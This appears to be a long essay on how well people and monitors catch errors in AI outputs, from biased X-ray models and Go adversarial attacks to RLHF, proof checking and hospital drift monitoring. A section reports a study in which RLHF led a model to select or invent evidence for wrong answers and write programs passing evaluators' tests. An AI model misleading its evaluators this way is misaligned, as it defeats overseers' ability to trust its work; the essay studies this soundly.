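On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, but a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. On these figures, using the AI lowers average accuracy once more than about one in five predictions come from the biased model. The clinicians' main error with the biased model was to diagnose conditions that the patients did not have.

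About half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. The researchers made the biased model's explanations obviously wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80, which has no bearing on the diagnosis. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. Jabbour had expected the clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly and stop relying on it.

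Explanations of this kind may not help much even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a highlighted image. The gain from adding the image was not significant. The experiment measured overall accuracy, not how often the surgeons caught the AI's errors.

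The clinicians in Jabbour's study did surprisingly badly given how much other evidence they had. Part of the reason is probably that the biased model's outputs were plausible in themselves. Pneumonia is a sensible diagnosis for an 82-year-old who can't breathe, and only the explanation showed that the model had reached it for a bad reason. To catch the error, a clinician had to treat the highlighted region as a reason to doubt the prediction and then reconsider a diagnosis that seemed reasonable. The clinicians were also answering a survey about patients they weren't treating, and might have tried harder on a ward.

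### When a visible formula hides the error

Showing people more of how a model works can make them worse at correcting it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, which was a simple sum.

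On the ten ordinary apartments in the first experiment, people did better with the model than without it, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions. The last two apartments had one bedroom and either two or three bathrooms. The model's formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prices were far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment less than people who could not. On the two-bathroom apartment, people with any model did worse than people with none.

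Seeing the formula didn't help participants, even though it showed the cause of the error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. Participants also had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who saw the formula could work out the model's high price quite well, and that price may have influenced them. Those who didn't see it tended to assume the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower.

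In the third experiment, people priced all the apartments before they heard that there was a model. Afterwards, those who saw the formula corrected the odd prices about as well as those who did not. The fourth experiment dropped the step of guessing the model's prediction. People who could see the formula again did worse, so that step can't be the whole explanation. But participants who also saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms made larger corrections, and among them the formula no longer made a significant difference.

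The researchers themselves could see from the formula that the model would overprice apartments with too many bathrooms, so they chose those apartments. A visible formula may therefore be more useful to someone looking for a model's weaknesses in advance than to someone judging one case after another.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Having information that the system lacked does not explain the difference, because reviewers in all three studies had some that could have led them to doubt the output. The hotline workers had the information from the call, the clinicians in Jabbour's study had symptoms and test results as well as the X-ray, and many of the people pricing apartments could see the number of bedrooms, which the simplest version of the model left out.

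The timing of the model's output seems to matter more. The hotline workers had heard the whole story before they saw a score, and the people in the third apartment experiment had already set their own prices. The clinicians and the participants in the other apartment experiments judged each case with the model's answer in front of them. This is suggestive at best, because the studies differ in many other ways. The hotline workers were responsible for real children and thought of the score as one input among several. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, making people commit to an answer first did not help. The Douglas County teams also formed a view first, but they held on to it regardless of the score.

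An independent expectation therefore seems to protect people from a wrong output, but it also makes them less likely to accept a right one. To tell the two apart, reviewers need evidence about whether the particular output is wrong, rather than general complaints about the tool. This evidence could be a family history that the score should have reflected, or a warning that the apartment is unusual.

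All the systems in these studies are simple by today's standards. Two were regression models that scored families from administrative records, one was a formula for apartment prices, and Jabbour's clinicians saw predictions in 2022 and early 2023. None of the studies tested a current model that can give fluent reasons for its answer and respond to objections. A newer hotline tool could use a transcript of the call, which would remove most of the workers' advantage.

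The bigger difficulty for anomaly spotting is the time it takes to form an expectation. The hotline workers could form one because they spent half an hour on every call. To do the same, the radiologist would have to read every scan before looking at the software's answer, which is the work the proposal was meant to take away from her. She could form a rough expectation from the referral note in seconds. That would be enough to make her question a 60-millilitre bleed in a man with a mild headache, but not to make her look for a small bleed that the software had missed.

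## Can reviewers judge outputs beyond their own expertise?

The hotline workers could question a risk score because they knew how to assess a family without one. AI systems increasingly produce work that its reviewer could not have done, such as a proof in a field she has never studied or a program that would take her weeks to write. She has no expectation of her own to compare it with, so she judges it by surface signs, like whether the text is fluent and detailed and whether the conclusion fits what she already believes.

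Surface signs work fairly well on weak systems, whose mistakes often look like mistakes. Suppose an older system gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 150 of the wrong answers look bad. A reviewer who goes by appearance stops 150 errors and lets 50 through. A newer system gets 60 of the same questions wrong, but only 20 of those answers look bad, so she stops 20 errors and lets 40 through. The newer system is still better to use, but she catches only 33% of its errors, compared with 75% of the older system's.

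A better system also gives more right answers that look wrong to the reviewer. If 50 of the newer system's 940 right answers strike her as absurd, she will reject those 50 to stop 20 wrong ones.

### Strange moves and blind spots in Go

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind to play the board game Go, played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play so early. A commentator on the English broadcast said he had thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play there at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

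A professional with the power to veto AlphaGo's moves might well have vetoed that one. Three days later, Lee surprised AlphaGo with an unusual move of his own, and the program replied with a series of moves that also baffled the commentators. These were blunders, and Lee won the game. The experts could not tell AlphaGo's brilliant moves from its terrible ones just by how strange they looked.

Later programs are much stronger than AlphaGo was in 2016, but they have a weakness that ordinary players can see. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though amateurs can beat it. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring-shaped chain of stones and slowly surrounds it, and KataGo does nothing to save the chain until too late.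 One of the researchers learned to use the strategy without a computer and convincingly beat a range of superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer then added positions of this kind to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that new attackers still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. Another attacker won 56% against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions before each move. The rings had new shapes, but the researchers judged that a person could easily handle them.

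An amateur reviewer could therefore have rescued KataGo in games where it was about to lose a large group, although she would have done harm by vetoing move 37, when the only argument against it was that good players don't play there. In the KataGo games, she could count the empty points around the ring and see that it was nearly surrounded. That is a specific reason for doubt, and she can confirm it without being a better player than the program.

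The example somewhat overstates what reviewers can do, because Wang and colleagues found the weakness by training a program to search for it. A reviewer who only watched KataGo's ordinary games might never have seen it matter. Go games also end with a result that shows who was right, which people who review legal advice or research often don't learn.

### Errors that pass inspection

Several experiments have measured how often people accept wrong answers from chatbots. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., Nature, 2024) compared older and newer models from three families on arithmetic, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information. The older models often avoided questions they couldn't answer. The newer ones gave more right answers, but they also tended to give sensible-looking wrong answers to questions an older model would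 have avoided. People who checked the answers marked wrong ones as right roughly 10% to 40% of the time, depending on the task and its difficulty.

The newer models still failed on some questions that people thought easy. The study found no level of difficulty at which the models were reliable enough for a reviewer to stop checking, so a reviewer who checked only the hard questions would miss some errors.

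Programmers have similar trouble, even though they can run the code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir and colleagues (2024) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions and found incorrect information in 52% of them. Twelve programmers then compared some of these answers with human-written ones. They overlooked the wrong information 39% of the time and preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, partly because it was thorough and well written. They often missed errors that could be found only by running the code or reading the documentation. The sample was small, and the model is several generations old.

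Training can make errors harder to spot. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was right. Some judged answers to questions about a long passage, and others judged solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, they approved more answers, but the answers were correct no more often. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the model had begun to select or invent evidence for wrong answers, and many of its faulty programs passed the tests that evaluators thought to try.

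The researchers also trained a model with a perfect reward, given only for answers that were actually correct. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers then rose much less than it had after training on approval. On the reading questions, evaluators found the explanations unconvincing and more often said they were unsure. On the programming problems, their confidence better predicted whether the program worked. This is good evidence that most of the harm came from training on approval rather than from training itself. However, a developer can use a perfect reward only on questions whose answers it already knows, and reviewers need the most help with the other questions.

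Experts sometimes make the opposite mistake and disregard a system they can't question. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports on radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital, who used AI tools to look for breast cancer, look for lung cancer and estimate bone age. The tools' results often differed from a radiologist's first opinion and came without an explanation, which left her less certain than before. In one department, the radiologists routinely worked out how the tool's result related to what they saw, and they regularly used it in their final judgments. In the other two, they didn't do this, and the tools had little influence on their decisions. The study describes how the radiologists worked and doesn't show whether they were right to ignore the tools, but ignoring them meant that the tools couldn't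 correct their mistakes.

These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. For current systems, the best evidence comes from mathematics, where even specialists have accepted false proofs. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on ten problems from mathematicians' unpublished research. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first considered one attempt likely to be correct, then reassessed it after criticism from experts and others. Experts eventually accepted about five of the ten.

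### Aids for a weaker judge

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but could confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is right. If a system shows its work in small steps, a reviewer may be able to check each one even though she could not have thought of them.

The longer a proof is, the more likely a reviewer is to doubt a correct step in it. Suppose a proof has 200 steps, all correct, and she doubts one correct step in 100. If her doubts are independent, she will doubt at least one step in 87% of such proofs. Even if she doubts only one correct step in 1,000, she will doubt at least one step in 18% of them. She therefore needs a way to resolve a doubt, such as a worked calculation or a source she can look up.

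Developers can train models to write steps that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model to convince a much smaller one that its solutions to school maths problems were correct. People with limited time then judged the correct solutions more accurately. The researchers also trained the strong model to write wrong solutions that would fool the smaller one, and people became worse at spotting those, so clear steps are not evidence that a system is trying to be right.

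Another option is to have an AI model criticise the answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise code. It found more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. This is a case of complementarity in which the person's part was to reject false criticisms, which is easier than finding errors.

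*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a critic called OSVerify that divides the work in a similar way. One AI agent proposes errors in a proof, and another decides whether each proposed error is real. Its developers tested it on collections of correct and incorrect proofs, deliberately using models too weak to solve the problems reliably. The table shows how many of the incorrect proofs each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones.

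| Method | Putnam competition problems | Hard2Verify collection | Research problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI judge | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 AI judgments | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained second agent | 90% | 83% | 62% |

A zero means that the judge could stay within the 5% limit only by accepting every proof. Confirming errors made a large difference, but the results on research problems are still modest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 research proofs are wrong. OSVerify would reject 58 of them, along with up to 45 of the 900 correct proofs. About 5% of the proofs it accepted would still be wrong, compared with 10% before the check. A reviewer who trusted every rejection could discard nearly as many correct proofs as wrong ones.

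Many of those false alarms could come from small gaps that a mathematician would ignore. Under the sensible rule in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), AI reviewers should report a missing argument only if the rest of the proof depends on it and a competent reader couldn't fill it in by standard methods.

Debate gives the reviewer two opposing arguments instead of one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked people questions about a story they hadn't read. Two copies of a stronger model had the story and argued for different answers, and they could quote passages, which a program checked against the text. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. The format suited the task, though, because a quotation can often settle a question about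 a story. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues used weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On other tasks it was sometimes better and sometimes worse than letting the judge answer alone.

A reviewer can also compare several independent answers. If three systems recommend doses of 5, 5 and 50 milligrams, she can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing any pharmacology. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, since models often share errors. The method also works poorly on long arguments, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have nothing in common.

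Agreement between critics can mislead in the same way. Liu and two colleagues used AI to help prove a number-theory conjecture that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no errors in an early draft. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one and suggested fixes for the three places the error affected. In another case, an AI-assisted proof passed three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, before OSVerify found an error that broke it. Liu is one of the people behind OSVerify and chose these cases to illustrate its strengths, so they show that a draft can pass a dozen reviews by strong models and still contain an error, but not how often OSVerify misses errors or invents them.

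### What a proof checker settles

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that claimed progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised fourteen others.

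Few mathematicians could assess more than a handful of the manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through thirty in number theory, his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a machine-checked proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Deleting badly written proofs from strangers is a good rule when the strangers are people, because most such proofs are wrong, but it works less well for a model that can prove hard theorems and explain them badly.

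An argument can be flawed even when its conclusion is true. Liu reports that OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems, and that experts confirmed the mistakes. OpenAI's internal review had missed them, but the main conclusions held after the corrections.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 42% of the results in the October release came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A mathematician or an AI model writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows logically from the previous ones. Style, reputation and surprise don't affect the result of the check. The kernel also avoids the 200-step problem, because it rejects a valid step only if it has a bug.

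The strongest example of what this makes possible came a few weeks later. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. No person could check that much code. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities explain why they had full confidence in the proof a day later. They confirmed four things:

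1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

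Using several checkers can catch errors that a bug in one of them would let through. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in different languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

Only the first of the four checks depended mainly on human judgment, and the Riemann hypothesis was an easy case for that check. The hypothesis says that all the points where a certain function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on one line. Its formal statement is short enough for a specialist to read closely, so people could accept a proof that none of them had read. Alpöge himself doesn't yet understand all of the proof's arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

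Most new results have no vetted statement in a library. On 10 October Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. If a formal statement leaves out a condition or defines a term slightly wrongly, the kernel will correctly certify a theorem that differs from the original problem.

People make such mistakes even when they are careful. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In seven other cases, the models found that the original paper had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem as printed was false. The researchers checked these findings and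 fixed the problems. So people still have to decide whether a formal statement means what they intended, but an AI critic can help. The errors it points out are short enough for a specialist to confirm.

A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A wrong proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When a user asked ChatGPT to translate the wrong proof into Lean, it wrote a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted that proof, so the theorem is true, but the argument the user wanted to check is still wrong.

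They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof, announced in September, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four additional derivatives of a function, but the Lean version needs five and so proves a weaker result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger bound in her own work cannot rely on the Lean proof for it.

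Translating a proof into Lean can still expose errors in the written version. GPT-5.6 Sol spent eight days translating almost all of *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026). On the second day it found gaps that several independent AI reviews had missed, and it repaired them.

Human reviewers can also reject a correct proof. An early audit of ten proofs that OpenAI released in August 2026 found what looked like a serious logical error in one of them. The software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was valid for the altered formula but not for the one in the manuscript, and the auditors withdrew it. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend checking the original document before relying on any objection about a sign or an index.

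A proof checker also doesn't show whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems on a list that the mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that "open" on the list meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. A valid Lean version of those solutions would not have exposed the mistake. Bloom recognised it because he knew what "open" meant on his list.

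Formal checking may be most valuable when an answer looks wrong to the experts. On 26 October OpenAI published a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which says that for some puzzles with yes-or-no variables, the time any method needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* notes that the hypothesis is widely believed and that hundreds of papers depend on it. According to Inc. Russia, two of the scientists who proposed it in 1999 are among those examining the disproof, which OpenAI released with a formal version in Lean at their group's request.

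A reviewer who judged by plausibility would reject the disproof, much as a professional Go player might have vetoed move 37. With a Lean proof, the examiners can verify whether the formal statement really contradicts the hypothesis and whether independent checkers accept the code. If both are true, the disproof is correct, however unlikely it seemed.

The radiologist has no such tool, because no set of axioms implies that a particular patient has a bleed. Her hospital can run a second scan or wait to see how the patient does, but someone has to decide what to do before either one shows whether the software was right.

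## Who notices first when circumstances change?

The radiologist can spot a newborn's scan or a two-litre bleed from a single case. A change in circumstances may show only across hundreds of cases, so both the radiologist and a detector that scores each scan separately can miss it.

### What can change

A hospital that becomes a trauma centre gets a new mix of cases, though a given scan still indicates the same diagnosis as before. Researchers call this covariate shift. The software may always have been less accurate on young accident victims, and it now processes more of their scans.

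How often an outcome occurs can also change, which is called label shift. Suppose the software marks 90% of bleeds and wrongly marks 5% of clear scans. If 100 scans in 1,000 show a bleed, it marks 135 scans, of which 90 (67%) show a bleed. Then doctors start ordering scans for milder headaches, and only 20 in 1,000 show a bleed. The software now marks 67 scans, of which 18 (27%) show a bleed. Its error rates on bleeds and on clear scans are the same as before, but a mark is now much weaker evidence of a bleed.

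Finally, concept drift occurs when the same sign comes to mean something else. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to a medical journal, gives the example of troponin, a protein that doctors measure to diagnose heart attacks. Older tests were positive almost only after a heart attack, but newer, more sensitive tests are also positive in many other conditions.

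In the table, x is everything the software receives about a case and y is the right answer.

| What changes | Definition | Do inputs alone show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of cases | P(x) changes, P(y given x) does not | Yes, with enough cases |
| How often an outcome occurs | P(y) changes, P(x given y) does not | Usually, because the mix of inputs changes too |
| What the same signs mean | P(y given x) changes, P(x) does not | No, only later outcomes do |

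In the headache example, the hospital could see the software's marks fall from 135 to 67 per 1,000 scans without knowing any diagnoses. If only the meaning of a sign changes, the software's inputs and outputs look the same as before, so no one can see the change until the outcomes arrive. Groh (2022) points out in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* that most real changes combine all of these.

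### How monitors work, and how many cases they need

A monitor that works without outcomes compares recent cases with a reference sample from a period when the software worked well. An image contains too many numbers to compare directly, so the monitor first reduces each image to a few, such as the software's output probabilities. Suppose 30% of last year's scans got a bleed probability below 1%, and 42% of this month's did. To test whether the 12-point gap could be chance, the monitor can pool the two samples, split them at random a thousand times and measure the gap each time. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce a gap at least that large, it raises an alarm.

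At that setting, about one comparison in 20 will raise an alarm when nothing has changed. A hospital that ran the monitor weekly would get two or three false alarms a year.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019), in *Failing Loudly*, tested monitors of this kind on small pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They changed the pictures, or the mix of categories, in ten ways and varied the number of new pictures from 10 to 10,000. Their best monitor used the classifier's output probabilities. The table shows how often it detected a change.

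| New pictures | Small changes | Medium changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 500 | 36% | 57% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% |

With 500 pictures, the monitor detected a medium change only slightly more than half the time. It did worse when one category became rarer, detecting the change 33% of the time with 500 pictures and 70% with 10,000.

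The monitors also detected harmless changes. The standard test set of handwritten digits differed from its training set, partly because the sixes leaned differently, but classifiers still read them perfectly well. Rabanser and colleagues suggest testing whether a change is harmful by having a program pick out the new pictures least like the old ones, then checking the classifier's answers on those. Someone has to supply the right answers, but only for those few pictures.

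Later work reduced the number of cases needed to detect a change. Ginsberg (2023), in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, trains extra classifiers to agree with the original one on its training data and to disagree with it on the new cases. If they can easily disagree, the training data did not determine how to classify the new cases. With 50 new photographs of everyday objects, this test detected a subtle change 83% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate.

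A person might notice little difference between the two groups of patients in Ginsberg's heart-disease data, because the nine measurements had similar ranges and averages in both. Yet a classifier trained on one group had an AUROC of 0.85 on that group and 0.42 on the other, which is worse than guessing. Ginsberg's test for such changes uses only the inputs, so it can't detect a change in how they relate to the disease.

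Tracking outcomes is a more direct way to notice a change, though it also takes many cases. Suppose the bleed software is right on 98% of scans and its accuracy drops to 96%. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop at a 5% false-alarm rate, the hospital needs about 450 scans with a confirmed diagnosis. If accuracy drops only to 97%, it needs about 1,500. The share of bleeds the software catches is the most important figure and takes the longest to check. To detect a drop from 90% to 80%, the hospital needs about 80 confirmed bleeds. If one scan in 20 shows a bleed and the department does 30 scans a day, collecting them takes nearly two months, plus the time needed to learn of the bleeds the software missed.

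Monitors can also check the software's calibration, or how well its probabilities match what happens. Of 200 scans that it gives a 10% chance of a bleed, about 20 should have one. If 32 do, something has probably changed, but a count of 24 could easily be due to chance.

### What hospital monitors caught and missed

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural test of monitors run on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario. The average AUROC of a classifier for 14 findings hardly changed during the first wave. A monitor that combined the images with the classifier's outputs did detect the change in the data, but with a delay, partly because the design compared 30-day batches with a 30-day gap between them.

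Kore and colleagues write that the changes were obvious to radiologists, who saw an unusual pattern in both lungs become common in March 2020 while other patients stayed away. They didn't measure when any radiologist noticed, but it seems very unlikely that one needed a statistical test to do so. The steady AUROC is also less reassuring because COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings it covered.

Kore and colleagues then artificially changed the recent sample by adding patients of one kind. When they added men, the monitor detected nothing with 500 images, and with 4,000 it detected the change only once the added men made up 40% of the sample. It detected an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35, but it took an extra 30% of patients over 65 for it to detect that change. They could not explain the difference. A hospital that relied on this monitor might therefore miss a change that mainly affected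 older patients.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, monitored a model that predicted deaths among 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. The monitor used the model's outputs from the previous 14 days and did not need to know which patients had died. It detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, after which the model's predictions worsened for several groups of patients. It also detected a shift in April 2020 that the researchers did not find when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years. The monitor detected nothing when two hospitals switched to the more sensitive troponin test, but the switch may not have affected this model's predictions, which used 91 kinds of information.

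An alarm does not show that the software has become less accurate. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal features of two chest X-ray classifiers without changing any output. A monitor of the features raised an alarm in all six tests, and a monitor of the outputs raised none. When the researchers altered the images, for example with blur or noise, the feature monitor raised an alarm for 97% of the changes and the output monitor for 52%. Both classifiers had fallen short of the researchers' standard for accuracy, and the changes were artificial, so the percentages may not carry over to a hospital. But a hospital that investigated every alarm from the feature monitor would do a lot of unnecessary work.

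Little evidence comes from monitors in daily use. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* mentions only a few recent reports of such monitors. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a simulation study using eye photographs, recommends testing its methods on recorded past changes before they are used live.

### The sepsis alert in Michigan

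The best-documented case of staff noticing a change comes from the University of Michigan's hospital, which used the Epic Sepsis Model. This widely used program estimates a patient's chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within six hours. The score runs from 0 to 100, and the hospital's alert threshold was 6, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

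In April 2020, nurses reported that the program was raising too many alerts. The hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital's committee on clinical AI, explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that would once have suggested sepsis could now easily be a symptom of COVID-19.

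In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked the nurses' reports against alert counts from Michigan and three other health systems. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% in the week of the first COVID-19 case to 11%, 15% and 21% in the next three weeks.

Some of that rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker. In the 24 hospitals, the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. If the hospitals had lost only patients who never triggered alerts, there would still have been 953 alerts, or 14% of the remaining patients. Cancelled surgery can explain less than half of the increase from 9% to 21%. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the alerts were correct, so the explanation about fever is plausible but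 unproven.

A simple daily count of alerts might have revealed the change as quickly as the nurses did. In a hospital with 500 patients, 9% is 45 alerts a day and 15% is 75. Chance would usually move the daily number by only six or so, so the increase would have stood out in the third week. The nurses may have complained just as early, but Wong and colleagues date only the pause. Nobody could have told from the count alone whether there was more sepsis or a new disease, which the bedside staff already knew.

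The nurses had reason to complain because the program gave them extra work. If the pandemic had instead made it miss sepsis, they would have received fewer alerts, and perhaps nobody would have reported anything. The case therefore supports relying on staff to report failures that disturb them, but it provides little evidence about failures that don't.

### Knowing the cause and counting the cases

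People's main advantage is that they can know the cause of a change before it affects any data. The radiology manager knows which day the new scanner arrives, and laboratory staff know when they will switch to a new test. A monitor can detect the change only after enough patients have passed through. Sudden changes with a visible cause, like the 2025 San Francisco power cut that disrupted driverless cars, are the easiest for people to notice.

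Knowing the cause also helps people interpret a change that a monitor has found. Finlayson and colleagues give an example in the *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*. When the American government's health insurance programmes introduced new codes and payment groups for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, and the reported death rate fell. In the monitoring data, this would look like an outbreak of a milder disease, but a billing clerk could have explained it. Groh argues more generally that a statistical shift is only a symptom of a change in how the data came about, and that people with expert knowledge can often identify the change itself.

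Knowing that something has changed isn't enough to tell whether the software will stay accurate, as the troponin switch in Toronto suggests, but a person's warning can tell the hospital when to check. Suppose the radiologist reports that a new scanner is in use, and a colleague establishes the correct diagnosis for each of its first 40 scans. The chance that the software made three or more mistakes is under 5% if it is still right 98% of the time, and about 78% if its accuracy has dropped to 90%. Forty scans are too few to reliably reveal a small drop, but they will usually reveal a serious one within days.

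People are worst at noticing slow changes. If the radiologist sees 75 scans a week and the share the software wrongly marks rises from 5% to 7%, she will meet about five wrong marks a week instead of four, which is well within normal weekly variation. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* gives a real example, a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested on patients from 2017 to 2019. Among every 100 admissions, the model missed one more of the 11 sepsis cases and raised seven more false alarms in the later group than in the earlier one. If the decline was steady, a doctor who worked there throughout would have seen false alarms rise by less than one per 100 patients each year.

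Finlayson and colleagues advise clinicians to report new equipment, new documentation templates, unusual groups of patients and recent events, and to ask often whether their own practice has changed. They recommend that a committee monitor accuracy and calibration, have the IT department flag changes that affect a model's data, and run a model in a new setting before showing anyone its output. The committee should also make reporting easy and tell people what came of their reports.

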